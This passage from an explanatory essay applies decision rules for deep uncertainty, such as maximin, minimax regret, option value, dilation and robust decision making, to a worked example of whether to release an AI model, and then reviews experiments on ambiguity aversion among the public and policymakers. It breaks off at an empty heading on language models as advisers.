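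The formal case for maximin has a gap that is especially relevant to catastrophes. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that Milnor's derivation assumes the same payoffs could occur in every state. In the release example, payoffs run from 0 to 10 in the safe state and from −1000 to 0 in the dangerous one, so the ranges share only 0. The symmetry condition then cannot force a developer to treat the two states alike. A developer could satisfy every condition in the derivation and still ignore the dangerous state and release the model to everyone. The derivation holds if the ranges overlap, as they do when the public defence programme is among the options.

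### The value of waiting

Milnor's conditions do not account for time, but a developer can often postpone a release and cannot always undo one. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has value even for someone who is neutral towards risk. Economists call this *option value*, or quasi-option value. It arises when better information is on the way, because an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use that information. A planner who compares only the expected results of acting now and never acting will make irreversible choices too often.

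Suppose waiting reduces utility by 1 unit and allows a perfect test. The developer then releases a safe model to everyone and withholds a dangerous one, so waiting has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p. Immediate full release has an expected utility of 10 − 1010p, so waiting is better if p exceeds 0.1%. Waiting is always better than immediate limited release, and it is better than withholding the model permanently if p is below 90%.

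A test that passes every safe model but catches only half of the dangerous ones is worth less. Waiting and then releasing fully has an expected utility of 9 − 510p, which beats immediate full release once p exceeds 0.2%. The developer could also respond to a pass with a limited release, which gives five bands:

| Probability of catastrophe | Best plan with the weaker test |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Full release now |
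| 0.2% to 0.74% | Wait, then full release if the model passes |
| 0.74% to 2% | Limited release now |
| 2% to 8.9% | Wait, then limited release if the model passes |
| Above 8.9% | Withholding without a test |

With the perfect test, the developer needs to know much less about p. For p between 0.01% and 10%, only full release and waiting are E-admissible, because limited release and withholding are never best. Maxmin expected utility favours waiting, which is worth at least 8 anywhere in the range, and so does minimax regret. Under plain maximin, however, the developer withholds without testing, because testing loses 1 unit if the model is dangerous and withholding loses nothing. This makes plain maximin hard to defend when a perfect test is available for a tenth of the possible benefit.

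The results depend on how good the test is and how much is lost by waiting. Under maxmin expected utility with the same range, waiting for an imperfect test is better than withholding the model only if the test catches more than 56% of dangerous models. If waiting loses 5 units because a rival takes the customers, an immediate limited release is better than waiting for the perfect test as long as p is below about 1%.

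A *staged release*, which starts with a few users and expands, lets the developer collect some of the benefits while waiting. The developer can close accounts, tighten safeguards or stop the expansion, but cannot recall published weights, make users forget what they learned, or undo an attack. How informative a first stage without incidents is depends on the share of dangerous models that would have caused an incident by then. If half of them would give a warning in time, the other half would do harm only after everyone had access, and the first stage loses 1 unit, staging is better than immediate full release when the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.2%, the same threshold as for the weaker test. The first stage gives no warning of an attacker who waits for wider access or needs many accounts.

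### When evidence widens the range

More information can leave a developer who uses a set of probabilities less certain, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose good evidence puts the probability that a model is dangerous at exactly 4%. A new automated check flags half of all models, but nobody knows whether flagged models are more or less likely to be dangerous than the others. Models that are both dangerous and flagged could make up anywhere from 0% to 4% of all models. Since half of all models are flagged, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous lies between 0% and 8%. The same range applies to a model without a flag, so the developer goes from an exact figure to a wide range whatever the check reports. Philosophers and statisticians call this *dilation*, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that it is common among sets of probabilities.

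Dilation can change the decision. Before the result, at a probability of 4%, limited release has an expected utility of 1.76, so the developer plans to go ahead with it. After either result, the lowest expected utility of limited release is −2.48, so a developer following maxmin expected utility withholds the model. The developer can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 1.76 units of utility to avoid seeing the result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never gives up utility to avoid information.

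Defenders of sets of probabilities answer that the wider range accurately describes what the developer knows. The 4% figure was for models in general, and the developer now knows that this model belongs to a group for which nobody has measured the figure. That seems right as an account of the evidence, but it does not explain why the developer should let a result of unknown meaning overturn its plan when it knew beforehand that either result would do so.

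Changing a plan in this way, without learning anything the plan had not allowed for, is called *dynamic inconsistency*. Puppe and Schlag interpret the independence condition as requiring consistency over time, so the ranking of options should not depend on whether people choose before or after learning that the choice is theirs. Unlike maxmin expected utility, minimax regret satisfies this condition. In the example of the automated check, it still selects limited release, whose largest regret over the new range is 4, compared with 10 for withholding. In other cases, however, following minimax regret can also lead people to abandon their plans.

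There are several proposed repairs, each with a cost:

- **Resolute choice.** Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can adopt the best plan at the start and carry it out. The developer would make the limited release whatever the check reported.
- **Sophisticated choice.** The developer predicts what it will later want and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow. This is how a person who thinks ahead escapes Elga's two bets, but here it means paying to avoid the check.
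- **A larger set.** Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider require the initial set to include every combination of the later possibilities. The developer would start with a range of 0% to 8% and withhold from the beginning. It would then be consistent, but only by admitting probabilities that its evidence had excluded.
- **Updating that respects the plan.** Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff revise the set in a way that keeps the original plan optimal. What the developer believes after the check then depends partly on what it had planned to do.

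A company can enforce resolute choice more easily than Elga's lone bettor, but it may also stick to its plan even when a test reveals something it had not foreseen. The written plan should therefore list the results that would change the decision, and the company should also reconsider the decision if it gets any result not on the list.

### Is a release ever single?

Developers release models repeatedly. If fifty independent releases each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. Ten companies that each make fifty such releases have about a 39% chance of causing at least one between them. If all fifty models would fail for the same reason or not at all, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 0.1%. Without any assumption about how the fifty releases are connected, the chance is between 0.1% and 5%.

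Someone who maximises expected utility and simply adds up the payoffs will reach the same conclusion whether they judge each release or the whole policy. One full release at a 0.1% risk is worth 8.99, and fifty are worth about 450. Looking at the whole policy is still a good way to check whether one believes the payoffs. A regulator who accepts a 0.1% risk for one release but finds 4.9% for fifty intolerable must reconsider something. Perhaps the loss of 1000 is too small a figure for the catastrophe, or a second catastrophe would be worse than the first because less would be left to recover with.

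The effect of a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe depends on whether it applies to each release or to all releases together. Fifty independent releases that each just satisfy a 1% cap have a 39% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. To keep the total below 1%, the cap on each release would have to be about 0.02%. A company that applies a cap to the total for its own fifty releases still leaves out everyone else's, which is a reason for a regulator to set the total.

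The policy view also changes the value of research. Suppose a perfect test costs 10 units to develop and nothing to reuse. At p = 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of 1 unit per release, so a developer considering a single release would not pay for it. Over fifty releases, it prevents an expected loss of 50 units. A developer that decides model by model could therefore reject the test every time, even though its total benefit would be five times its cost.

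## Robust decision making and computer comparisons of the rules

The rules so far only rank options that someone has already thought of. The developer's original three options did not include waiting for a test, which beat all three when the test was good enough. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making* (RDM) partly to help find good options. Analysts using RDM run each option through a computer model under many sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and run it again.

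The method grew out of an argument at RAND about war simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying that the models were meant to give insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight could come from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Bankes later answered that even a model too poor to predict anything can connect assumptions to consequences, so running it thousands of times can show which assumptions matter for a choice. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

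### How the method works

An ordinary analysis starts with a forecast and recommends the option that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running this analysis backward, from a proposed option to the futures in which it would fail. A *future* is one complete set of assumptions about everything uncertain. There are four steps:

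1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them.
2. A computer calculates how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Analysts search the results for a few simple conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from the rest. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
4. The decision makers compare the options' strengths and weaknesses, and propose new options that deal with the failures. These go back to the first step.

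RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, varying six quantities, and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in 120 futures. RAND found that the failures came from three conditions occurring together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two occurred, the plan did reasonably well.

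The agency then considered a better plan, in which it would take the same early actions, check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and respond if it was. This reduced the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, and this version failed in 25 futures. Further measures would have prevented almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. RAND picked the futures to cover a range of assumptions and did not need to say how likely each one was, so the original 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

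RDM can also reveal that a dispute depends on an assumption that few people were discussing. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 quantities and found that two mattered most for whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would compensate anyway. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would be expensive, but they had assumed Congress would compensate none of those losses. At almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant part in the debate, though they are judging their own work.

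### Twelve futures by hand

The release example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the developer is unsure how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. The probability p could be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the loss after full release could be 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The loss after limited release is always a tenth as large. Combining the four probabilities with the three losses gives twelve futures. Each cell below gives the expected utility of full release, then that of limited release. Withholding always has an expected utility of 0.

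| p | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.99 / 6.00 | 9.90 / 5.99 | 9.00 / 5.90 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 / 5.98 | 8.99 / 5.89 | −0.01 / 4.99 |
| 1% | 8.90 / 5.84 | −0.10 / 4.94 | −90.10 / −4.06 |
| 10% | −1.00 / 4.40 | −91.00 / −4.60 | −991.00 / −94.60 |

Suppose an option succeeds in a future if its regret is at most 5, meaning that it comes within 5 units of the best option in that future. Limited release then succeeds in 11 of the 12 futures, while full release and withholding succeed in 6 each.

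In the next step, scenario discovery, analysts judge a description of an option's failures by its *coverage*, the share of all failures that it includes, and its *density*, the share of the futures it includes that are failures. "Full release fails when p is 10%" has a density of 100%, because all three of those futures are failures, but a coverage of only 50%. "Full release fails when p is 1% or more" includes six futures, five of which are failures, and leaves out one failure, so its coverage and density are both 83%. "Full release fails when p multiplied by the loss is at least 10" has 100% coverage and density. Search programs might miss this description because they usually look for limits on separate quantities, which people find easier to understand.

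In the twelve futures, limited release fails only when p is 10% and the loss is 10,000. This is somewhat misleading, because none of the futures has a p between 1% and 10%. With the largest loss, limited release falls more than 5 units short of withholding once p passes about 1.1%. A coarse set of futures can make an option look safer than it is, which is one reason RDM analysts run so many futures.

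The developer can now ask how likely the bad future would have to be before limited release stopped being worthwhile. Limited release has an average expected utility of 3.75 across the other eleven futures. If those eleven are equally likely, limited release beats withholding as long as the bad future has a probability below about 3.8%. The developer still has to judge whether it does, but this is one well-defined question that comes at the end of the analysis. People who disagree about p in general may be able to agree on whether the future with a 10% chance of the largest catastrophe is that unlikely.

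### Redesigning the limited release

Knowing about the single failure also helps the developer redesign the limited release. Suppose it vets users more strictly, restricts what each account can do and closes suspicious accounts within minutes. These measures lower the payoff of a safe limited release from 6 to 5, but a catastrophe now causes a two-hundredth of the loss that would follow full release. In the worst future, the loss is 50 instead of 1,000. This tighter release comes within 5 units of the best option in all twelve futures, with a largest shortfall of 4.99.

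Because the measures reduce the benefit by 1 unit, they must cut the loss in the worst future from 1,000 to 95 or less. RDM can produce this target, but engineers have to find out whether any measures meet it.

The redesign also brings the decision rules closer together:

| Rule applied to the twelve futures | Choice among the original three | Choice with the tighter release added |
|---|---|---|
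| Maximin | Withholding | Withholding |
| Minimax regret | Withholding | Tighter release |
| Highest average, with all futures equally likely | Withholding | Tighter release |
| Most futures within 3 units of the best option | Full release | Tie between full and tighter release |
| Most futures within 5 units | Limited release | Tighter release |
| Most futures within 10 units | Withholding | Tie between withholding and tighter release |

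With the original options, counting successes can favour any of the three, depending on the *tolerance*, which is how far an option can fall short of the best one and still count as a success. At a tolerance of 3, full release succeeds in six futures and the others in three each. At a tolerance of 10, withholding succeeds in all twelve. The count also ignores the size of a failure. At a tolerance of 5, limited release fails in one future by almost 90 units and full release fails in another by 0.004, but each counts as one failure. A developer who only counted successes at this tolerance would choose limited release without noticing that maximin, minimax regret and equal weights all favour withholding.

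Once the tighter release is available, only maximin still ranks withholding first in every case. Adding an option that does fairly well across scenarios can make the choice of rule much less important, and developers have more control over what options they have than over which rule is correct.

### A lake with an unknown tipping point

Several studies have run competing rules on the same problem. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a lake that can absorb some pollution but changes abruptly, and perhaps permanently, past an unknown tipping point. *Lab 4*, a university exercise based on the same model, describes the lake's two conditions. In one, the water is fairly clear. In the other, high levels of phosphorus feed heavy plant growth, the water turns murky and few species survive.

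Each year the lake keeps a fixed fraction of its phosphorus and receives more from people and nature. If it keeps half and receives 10 units a year, for example, the level settles at 20. That level is harmless if the tipping point is 25 and ruinous if it is 15. Banning the economic activity that causes the pollution would mean losing its benefits, just as withholding a model means losing the benefits of its release.

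Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches: giving up some performance under the best estimate to become less sensitive to errors in it, performing acceptably over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. The three robust approaches led to similar strategies and preserved the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its problems.

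All three approaches favour limited release when applied to the original release options. With the usual loss of 1,000, limited release gives up about 3 units compared with full release if p is 0.1%. But if p is really 10%, the expected utility of full release falls by 100 units and that of limited release by about 10. Limited release succeeds in the most futures at a tolerance of 5, and a developer can later expand it or stop it. The agreement is weak evidence about which option is right, because the three approaches are versions of one idea and leave out rules, such as maximin, that would favour a different option.

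Lempert and Collins found that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. The second condition matters because a developer who can only release a model to everyone or withhold it has no compromise to choose, however deep the uncertainty.

### Climate policy

An early RDM study by David Robalino and Lempert, published in 2000, compared four climate policies: carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both, and neither. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and energy use since 1950, and searched for the most varied set of these, which gave 1,611 futures. Although all of them matched the past, their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining taxes with subsidies was the most robust policy.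 It had low regret in the most futures, and it was also the best policy by minimax regret.

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used robust decision making and info-gap analysis to evaluate paths for greenhouse gas emissions when warming past some unknown point might cause the Atlantic ocean circulation to collapse abruptly. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, which discusses the preprint, they compared four strategies under 2,662 combinations of assumptions. The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. The methods differed in the order of the analysis, in how they treated gains and losses, and in how they used imprecise information about probabilities.

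According to the review, there were only 2,662 combinations, so a computer could have checked every strategy in all of them and there was no reason to search outward from an estimate. That seems right, and it favours RDM whenever the set of futures is small enough to check completely. Another criticism in the review is that the preprint did not specify the function that produced the results, so nobody could recalculate them. A regulator who receives this kind of analysis from a company should ask for the model as well as the conclusions.

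### One hundred climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues published a much larger comparison in July 2026, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They combined five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the damage from warming, giving 100 model structures. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each structure, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 structures.

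Within each structure, they averaged over quantities whose probability distributions researchers have estimated, such as climate sensitivity. They applied minimax regret only to the choice between structures, which have no agreed probabilities. An AI developer could do the same, for example by averaging over a measured failure rate of its safeguards without assigning probabilities to how attackers would behave.

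The minimax-regret path, the one whose largest regret is smallest, brings carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths reach zero later, and 30% only after 2100. Peak warming on the minimax-regret path averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of paths and structures, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. Maximising average welfare, with every structure treated as equally likely, gives a path that reaches zero almost thirty years later than the minimax-regret path.

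The rules disagree because erring in one direction causes more regret than erring in the other. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Minimax regret ranks options by their largest regret, while an average gives that figure less weight. The gap is wider in the release example, where the largest regret across the twelve futures is 991 for full release and 10 for withholding.

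Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret. It too reaches zero emissions in 2050, and they conclude that the result does not depend much on how one measures regret. The arithmetic suggests instead that this path came out best because the search covered only the 100 candidates. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best path in each structure minus the path's own average welfare. The first figure is the same for every path, so the path with the highest average welfare must also have the lowest average regret. The equal-weights path maximised average welfare, so if both searches faced the same limits on how fast emissions can fall, its average regret must be at least as low as that of the path that reaches zero in 2050. The search missed it because it was not among the candidates. The gap of almost thirty years between these two paths therefore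 comes from the list of candidates, not from aversion to regret. Minimax regret does differ from maximising average welfare, but that search covered only the same 100 candidates, so part of the difference between its result and the equal-weights path could have the same cause.

The minimax result also depends heavily on a minority of the structures. The highest regrets come mainly from futures in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth. The damage model most responsible, from a 2015 paper by Marshall Burke and colleagues, appears in 20 of the 100 structures. It also predicts that warming could make cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia thousands of times richer over several centuries. Rennels and colleagues thought this unreasonable and capped any country's gain at 500% of its output. The correction is sensible, but it means that the analysts' judgement of what is plausible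 helped determine the results.

They also acknowledge that they left out climate tipping points, had few models of the cost of cutting emissions, and did not let policies change as people learn. The last omission would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer can restrict access after a warning.

### Why the rules disagree

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) give the most general explanation in *Robustness Metrics*. They trace disagreements between measures of robustness to three choices: whether to judge an option by its own results or by its regret, how much to focus on bad futures, and whether to reward good results or steady ones. The ranking of two options is stable if it doesn't depend on these choices. Their tests on plans for Adelaide's water supply, the operation of a lake in Italy, and flood protection for an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine confirmed this explanation.

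The account fits the release example well. Maximin and minimax regret both evaluate each option by its worst future but measure "worst" differently, so they select different options once the tighter release is available. Counting successes does not account for how bad the worst future is. A measure that rewarded only steadiness would rank withholding first because withholding scores 0 in every future, even if every other option scored better in all twelve.

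The choice of measure can affect the design of a policy as well as the ranking. *How robust is a robust policy?* applies five measures to a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. The policy adapts over time, so its designers must specify in advance what will trigger a change and what the change will be. Both depend on the measure, and each measure emphasises a different aspect of robustness. A developer planning a staged release would have the same problem. Under a worst-case measure, a single serious incident might stop the expansion, while a measure based on average results might allow it to continue.

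### Is there an AI model to run?

All these studies used a simulation of the system they examined. There is no comparable model of how a frontier AI release leads to a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues say that the suitability of RDM for frontier AI "remains largely untested", although analysts use it widely for climate and disaster risk. They say the same of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods for weighing several criteria at once, so the lack of testing does not put RDM at a particular disadvantage.

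Some existing models could serve as starting points. Ziosi and colleagues mention nine step-by-step models of cyberattacks, and Gan's model compares thousands of ways for an AI company to divide its computing power. Analysts could run such models under many more assumptions, and RDM does not require them to believe any single run.

These methods do need the model to include the ways an option can fail. In the twelve futures, limited release always causes a tenth of the loss of full release. But a vetted user might copy the model and publish it, and a catastrophe would then be as bad as after full release. If that always happened, limited release would succeed in 9 of the 12 futures, the same number as full release, instead of 11. The developer should then focus on preventing theft, since stricter limits on each account might achieve very little. More runs would not reveal this unless the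 analyst varied the one-tenth figure.

Analysts also have no past AI catastrophes with which to narrow the set of possible futures. Robalino and Lempert, by contrast, could discard any combination of inputs that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic data. Analysts could require a model to match the record of smaller AI incidents, such as AI-assisted fraud, but many very different assumptions about catastrophes would fit that record equally well.

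The usual remedy in RDM, an adaptive plan, may also work less well for AI releases. A water agency that checks its supply every five years can expect a shortage to develop slowly enough for it to respond. An attack with a stolen or misused model might take days and give no warning. For this reason, the tighter release in the example relies on closing accounts within minutes, and a developer would have to test whether it can do so.

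For now, RDM is probably most realistic as a stress test of a release plan. A developer could ask staff, outside experts and critics to propose assumptions that would make the plan fail, run a simple model over all of them, and publish the conditions under which the plan fails. A regulator would then know what has to be true for the plan to work, though this would not prove it safe.

### Does counting futures bring back probabilities?

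Many RDM analyses recommend the option that does acceptably well in the largest share of futures. Philosophers call this norm *robust satisficing*; "satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting a result that is good enough. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad defend the norm in *Tough Enough?* (2022) and consider two objections. The first is that the norm may seem sensible only because people tacitly assume that an option which succeeds in more futures is more likely to succeed. The second is that there is no obvious reason to settle for good enough when one could look for the best option by a standard that already rewards robustness.

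Part of their answer draws on the theory of voting. Suppose each future is a voter who approves of every option that would do well enough in that future. The option with the most approvals can be chosen without saying which future is likely, just as an election can be decided without saying which voter is right. The comparison also gives a reason for satisficing. Under a rule that adds up scores, a single voter with extreme views can decide the outcome. In an average over the twelve futures, the one with p = 10% and a loss of 10,000 does this, whereas in an approval vote it has only one vote in twelve.

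This limit is hard to accept for a possible catastrophe. The extreme future has an extreme effect on the average because a great many people might die in it, which is a good reason to give it more weight. Futures also lack the equal rights that justify giving voters equal votes. A future is only a set of assumptions, and an analyst can write down as many futures as they like. Splitting one future into two similar ones gives it a second vote. Counting, like equal weights, therefore violates column duplication, Milnor's condition that splitting a state should change nothing.

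The spacing of the futures alone can change the choice. The values of p in the example rise by factors of ten. Suppose the analyst spaces them evenly instead, at 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%, and keeps the same three losses and the tolerance of 5. Withholding then succeeds in ten futures, limited release in eight and full release in three. Limited release does best with the original values and withholding does best with the evenly spaced ones, although both sets lie within the developer's range of 0.01% to 10% and neither assigns probabilities to the futures. The same problem arose when the developer tried to take the midpoint of the range.

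*Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) examines this issue in water planning, where scenarios can be selected in many ways. A developer can at least repeat the analysis with several sets of scenarios and report whether the choice changes. A regulator could go further and specify the scenarios itself, so that a company could not add harmless ones until its preferred option ranked first.

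The objection about hidden weights applies only to some comparisons. With the original twelve futures and a tolerance of 5, limited release succeeds in every future where full release succeeds, and in five others, so preferring it to full release on this standard requires no weights, as in the info-gap analysis. Comparing limited release with withholding does require weights. Limited release succeeds in six futures where withholding fails, but withholding succeeds in the one future where limited release fails, and somebody has to judge whether that future matters more than the other six. The tighter release succeeds in all twelve futures, so for this set it would make that judgement unnecessary.

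## How people and officials choose when probabilities are unknown

The formal rules all require someone to make a judgement, such as how much weight to put on the worst case, or how many ordinary futures one catastrophic future should outweigh. An official might hope to settle these judgements by finding out how people choose when they do not know the probabilities. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly in experiments with coloured balls and small prizes.

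### Ellsberg's three-colour problem

Gilboa and Schmeidler built maxmin expected utility on Ellsberg's two-urn problem, in which most people prefer the urn whose mixture they know. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), also described a problem with one urn, which shows more directly what is wrong with such choices from the standpoint of expected utility. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and four bets pay as follows:

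| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, which violates Savage's second postulate, the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a state in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. If the ball is red or black, III pays the same as I, and IV pays the same as II. Anyone who prefers I to II should therefore also prefer III to IV. No probabilities can explain the common choices, because preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring IV to III implies the opposite.

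The sure-thing principle is close to Milnor's column linearity. A person who makes the two-urn choices can keep the sure-thing principle only by giving up Savage's first postulate, which requires a complete and consistent ranking of options.

Ellsberg points out that these choices don't fit the older cautious rules. All four bets have a worst outcome of $0 and a best outcome of $100, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank them equally. Minimax regret also gives a tie within each pair, even when one calculates regret over the whole range of possible mixtures. Maxmin expected utility does fit the choices, because the lowest expected value is higher for bet I (about $33) than for II ($0), and higher for IV (about $67) than for III (about $33). α-maxmin fits too, as long as α is above one half.

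Ellsberg relied on the answers of people he had asked, many of them experts in decision theory, and ran no controlled experiment. Some, including Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Others broke them and, after thinking it over, kept their choices. Savage was among these when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as the likelihoods it suggests. He expected the effect wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and his example, the results of research and development, would cover a new frontier model.

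### Likely and unlikely events, gains and losses

Economists call a preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. Most of the evidence for it comes from bets with a moderate chance of winning, whereas a catastrophe is an unlikely loss. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested both kinds of bet in one experiment with 501 participants. Each participant received €20, picked a colour, and then chose between two bags of 100 chips. One bag offered a known chance of 50% or 10%. The other held an unknown mixture of two or ten colours, and the outcome depended on whether the participant's colour was drawn. A second task measured which known chance participants considered as good as the unknown one. The experimenters classed participants as neutral to ambiguity if that known chance was very close to 50% or 10%.

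| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Chose the unknown bag (without neutral people) | Equally good known chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, two colours | 38.9% | 15.4% | 48% |
| Lose €20, two colours | 47.9% | 64.7% | 53% |
| Win €20, ten colours | 57.7% | 71.4% | 12% |
| Lose €20, ten colours | 63.0% | 28.0% | 9% |
| Lose €10 on one colour in ten, otherwise win €10 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 12% |

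Only the first bet gives the classic result in the whole sample, and even there most people were close to neutral. For the unlikely loss, most participants chose the unknown bag, but most of the 25 who were not neutral avoided it. The percentages imply that 39 of the 48 neutral participants chose the unknown bag, which is more than one would expect if they were truly indifferent. Many of them may have had a slight preference that the second task was too coarse to detect. Either way, the answers of 25 people are a weak basis for saying that the public wants extra caution about unlikely losses.

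The last bet most resembles a release because it combines a probable gain with an improbable loss. People showed no aversion to the unknown chance when they chose directly between the bags. In the second task they showed a little, accepting a known 12% chance of losing instead of an unknown chance that should average 10%.

The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), also reports mostly neutrality or a preference for ambiguity when the choice involves losses or low likelihoods. In *Off the charts* (2018), l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much less for losses.

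### How much people differ

*The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) surveyed 2,177 Dutch adults up to six times between 2018 and 2021. Respondents chose between a known chance of winning €20 and a bet that paid €20 if the Amsterdam stock index did something specified, such as rise by more than 10% in six months. The index had risen that much in 24% of past periods. Individuals differed widely, but on average they considered this bet as good as a known 36% chance. They considered the opposite bet, which would have won 76% of the time, as good as a 52% chance. The two figures add up to less than 100%, a sign of mild ambiguity aversion. They are also much closer together than the historical frequencies, so people reacted too little to differences in likelihood. This insensitivity would be a serious weakness in a release decision,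 where the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of catastrophe can change the best option.

The study sorted respondents into four types. About 30% were nearly neutral toward ambiguity, 27% were averse to it, 23% sought it, and 20% answered so erratically that their choices revealed little. Aversion was largely stable over time after correction for measurement error, and it carried over from the stock market to bets on winter temperatures. The types also predicted who held risky investments. Outside the erratic group, these attitudes therefore seem to be real traits that differ from person to person.

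Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reach a similar conclusion from a setting much like the three-colour urn. In their experiment, 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, while the probabilities for the other two were unknown. A model that treats all three states as equally likely better described 44.8% of the participants, and a model based on α-maxmin better described 42.9%. The best-fitting α was usually just above one half. Dembo and colleagues warn against using any one model to describe everybody.

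### Policymakers at a climate conference

Officials might be expected to choose differently from students, since uncertainty is part of their work. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), tested 80 people at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Of these, 43 were negotiators and the rest were mostly researchers and representatives of campaign groups. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one participant in fifty played for real money. The researchers later repeated the test with 189 students, for €15. Participants picked a colour and compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls with three others:

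- a *coin-toss urn*, with 100 red balls or 100 black ones depending on a fair coin;
- an *expert urn*, which one expert says is all red and an equally good expert says is all black;
- an *unknown urn*, with 100 balls in an unknown mixture.

The coin-toss urn is a *compound risk*, a risk that comes in stages with known odds. A bet on it wins half the time, so someone who maximizes expected utility would be indifferent between it and the 50–50 urn. If the people who avoid the unknown urn also avoid this one, their apparent ambiguity aversion may only be difficulty reasoning about probabilities.

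| Preferred the 50–50 urn to | Policymakers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| The coin-toss urn | 30% | 17% |
| The expert urn | 51% | 62% |
| The unknown urn | 57.5% | 70.4% |

Of the 46 policymakers who avoided the unknown urn, 22 were indifferent about the coin-toss urn, as were 93 of the 133 students. Policymakers who were better with numbers were more likely to handle the coin toss correctly (67%, compared with 35% of the others), but they were no closer to neutral about the unknown urn. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion need not come from an inability to calculate. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites an experiment that supports this conclusion, in which an intervention to reduce aversion to compound risks did not affect ambiguity aversion.

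The conclusion is less certain for the negotiators. Thirty of them were not neutral about the unknown urn, and only 7 of those 30 handled the coin toss correctly, compared with 17 of 28 among the other delegates. For many negotiators, the experiment therefore can't distinguish a considered dislike of unknown odds from a mistake about known ones.

The expert urn most closely resembles the situation of an AI regulator, who also hears from qualified people who contradict each other. Of the 41 policymakers who avoided it, 34 also avoided the unknown urn. This suggests that many officials treat a dispute between experts much as they treat a lack of information, rather than simply averaging the two opinions.

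### Language models as advisers

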